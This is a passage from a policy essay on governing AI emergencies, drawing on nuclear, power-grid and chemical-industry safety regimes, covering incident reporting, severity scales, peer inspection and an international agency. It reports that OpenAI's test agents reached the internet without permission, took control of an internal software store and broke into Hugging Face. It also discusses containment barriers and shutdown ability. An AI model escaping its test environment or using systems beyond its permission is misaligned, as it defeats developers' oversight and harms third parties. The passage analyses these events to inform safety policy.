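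The grid analogy fits the speed of AI agents, which can do damage before a committee can meet, but it doesn't fit the incentives of AI developers. Companies on the same grid lose power together, so each wants its neighbours' defences to work. An AI developer, however, may gain a rival's customers when that rival has to shut down a model.

### Notification duties and severity scales

Notification duties carry over better than most of the other arrangements. The leading developers are few enough for a law to identify them. They also need to agree only on a list of reportable events, such as an agent taking control of a system it was not supposed to use, and not on what counts as a catastrophe.

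Outsiders can't see most AI incidents. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden, but nothing comparable leaves a data centre when an internal test goes wrong. If a company has only a 20 per cent chance of being found out, reporting an incident is in its interest only if being caught concealing it would do the company more than five times as much harm as reporting it. A law that relies on developers to report themselves therefore needs other sources of information too, such as whistleblowers, cloud companies and victims.

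Mengesha doubts that AI incidents will fit neatly on a scale, because their harms have unclear boundaries. Psychological harm to users, for instance, may build up gradually, with no moment when anyone would declare an emergency. This is a good argument against using one scale for every AI harm. However, American reactor operators mostly count the barriers that have failed rather than waiting to measure harm.

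AI developers could do the same for models that escape control. The barriers might be the test environment, the developer's other systems, and the developer's ability to shut the model down. OpenAI's agents had crossed the first by late May 2026, when they reached the internet without permission, and the second by 5 July, when OpenAI discovered that they controlled an internal software store. At a reactor, losing two barriers means at least a site area emergency. An equivalent rule would have required OpenAI to declare a serious incident six days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But such a scale would miss a person who uses a well-contained model to design a weapon, so misuse would need a separate scale.

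### Peer inspection among rivals

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that AI industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, can learn from voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains why AI developers might want to inspect one another. An "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation, much as the original accident damaged every reactor owner's, but each developer is tempted to skimp on safety because most of the harm would fall on the others.

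Even well-meaning developers can release a dangerous system by mistake. Suppose five developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe to release. If their errors are independent, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will release it. Trout, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues, calls this the unilateralist's curse. Inspections could reduce it by letting developers see one another's evidence before anyone acts.

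Trout thinks the Forum is still very far from resembling INPO, the American reactor operators' inspection body. INPO gets much of its power from other organisations, because a reactor owner must join it to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and the federal regulator can revoke a licence. Trout would give AI developers a similar reason to cooperate by requiring them to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together. The insurer would inspect its members, and government backing would protect their cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Trout works for a company that insures AI and could benefit from such a requirement, though the company did not fund the research.

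INPO's experience with new companies suggests that a shared reputation may not be enough to bring in competitors. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. A former federal regulator told Camacho that businesses will question anything that doesn't directly add to profit. The start-up Aalo said it was too early to commit because it didn't yet know how the government would oversee small reactors. In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself, according to *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (Nuclear News, 2026). Others may follow once they have plants to inspect.

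AI developers have another reason to refuse peer inspectors, because an engineer from a rival company could learn how to train a better model. Utility engineers learn little of commercial value from inspecting each other's plants. AI developers would find it easier to admit inspectors who don't work for any developer. RAND has outlined four possible models for AI security, including an industry consortium that certifies companies and a set of standards that the government enforces. Experience in the nuclear industry supports combining those two, since INPO had trouble changing the worst-run plants until the regulator stepped in.

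### Automatic triggers and pooled resources

AI developers have no shared measurement like the grid frequency that triggers load shedding. They choose when to test a model and how to interpret the score, so they would face the kind of uncertain threshold that destroyed cooperation in laboratory experiments.

Automatic triggers are more practical inside a single company, where a false alarm that stops a test wastes only some computing time. But automatically shutting off a model that a hospital depends on could harm patients, and Spain's blackout showed how protective switches can worsen conditions for one another. Testing and training are sensible places to start because a mistaken shutdown there hurts few people outside the company.

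Rivalry is less of an obstacle to pooling emergency help, because the organisation that needs it is often a victim rather than a competing developer. The larger problem is that many victims may need help at the same time. Suppose ten emergency teams serve 200 hospitals, each with a 1 per cent chance of needing a team on a given day. Ten teams will almost always be enough if the incidents are independent, but all 200 hospitals may need one on the same day if they use the same faulty agent. An AI pool should therefore include resources that everyone can use at once, such as a software patch, a description of the attack, or approved access to a model that can analyse it.

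### An atomic energy agency for AI

Some researchers want an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to CIRSD, a policy institute, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman supports the idea and several nuclear specialists criticize it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives a detailed plan. The agency would set safety standards, monitor the training of frontier models, and help countries share the benefits of AI. A companion treaty would restrict advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency had certified.

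Belfield mainly argues that frontier training needs huge data centres and scarce chips. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield acknowledges that the nuclear regime took decades to build, but notes that it started small. The IAEA's first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors.

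Critics reply that inspectors can't measure AI capabilities, which matter most. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, and argues that AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. Counting chips can show who is able to train a large model, but not whether that model can hack into a bank. And once somebody steals or publishes a model, others can copy it without training it again, whereas enriched uranium can't be copied.

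In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add that the main techniques for building AI are well known and that rival states can match the best models within months. Belfield concedes that his plan would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for giant data centres. The agency could help verify an agreement to slow new training, but could do little about a model already in circulation.

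These objections apply mainly to the control of nuclear weapons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that civilian nuclear power is a better comparison for AI, and it is right about emergency planning. Emergency classes, plant inspections and the insurance pool work because each reactor has a known operator whom the authorities can hold responsible, not because uranium is scarce. An AI model also has such an operator while its developer controls it.

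Hatz also cites research on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required great trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The United States and China might therefore find it easier to exchange brief incident notices than to inspect each other's data centres.

### General resilience, or only one chance

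*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, sets out a broader alternative. They expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier general-purpose technologies, and they want governments to prepare society to absorb harm from many sources. To guard against biological attacks, for example, they favour screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because defences would then depend on a single barrier that one technical advance could break.

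They support some features of the older regimes, listing early warning systems and compulsory reporting of harmful events among the measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be. They also concede that governments have underinvested in resilience, which requires many agencies to act together. Mengesha makes a similar complaint. The main disagreement is over licences and limits on releasing models.

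The attack on Hugging Face weakens one of their arguments. They expect organisations to try AI systems in less important settings first, and to shut down and redesign any that behave badly there. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, and staff had let testing continue after earlier warnings. But Hugging Face shut the agents out and OpenAI changed its procedures, so there was still time to learn from the failure.

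According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people must succeed on the first try at making a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than humans, share human aims. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repair. A comment on *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes Yudkowsky as doubting that practice on weaker systems would help much, because the problem changes as AI becomes more capable.

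If they are right, no hotline or emergency team would help after the decisive failure, and governments should concentrate on preventing anyone from building such a system. But their conclusion depends on disputed assumptions, as Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Smaller emergencies may also come first, and a good response to those could save lives and give governments a reason to stop. The incidents of 2026 show only that some failures are survivable.

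In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) similarly defends the normal-technology view unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously. By November, Anthropic expected AI to double the pace of AI progress. A doubling would not necessarily be such a break, but it makes it riskier to assume that institutions will have decades to learn.

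### Failed regimes and the role of disaster

Researchers tend to study regimes that survived. Suppose twenty industries set up inspection bodies, fifteen of those bodies failed, and scholars wrote only about the other five. A reader of their books would wrongly conclude that inspection bodies usually last.

The chemical industry is a less encouraging example than INPO. American chemical companies launched a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme had no effective penalties at the time. Oil companies also had INPO as a model after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill. Claims Journal (2010) reported that INPO officials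 were preparing to address the presidential commission on the spill. The next year, the industry put its new safety centre inside its main lobbying group, although the commission had wanted an independent body.

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviets saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might view a proposal to slow AI development the same way if it would preserve an American lead.

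Disasters also helped to create many of the regimes that people now recommend for AI. INPO followed Three Mile Island, the nuclear notification treaty followed Chernobyl, and mandatory American grid standards followed the 2003 blackout. The accidents also frightened managers and voters, so the new rules may have contributed less to later improvements than people assume. Trout points out that reactor owners had been liable for one another's accidents since 1975 but created INPO only after Three Mile Island, four years later. That is a short period to judge from, but it suggests that the prospect of a large, distant liability may not be enough to make rivals police one another.

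Two nuclear arrangements, both from 1957, came before any major accident at a commercial power plant. The Price-Anderson Act paired compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. The IAEA offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology, accompanied by safeguards. In each case, governments attached duties to something the recipients wanted. They could try the same with AI developers by requiring inspections in exchange for access to scarce chips or protection from antitrust suits.
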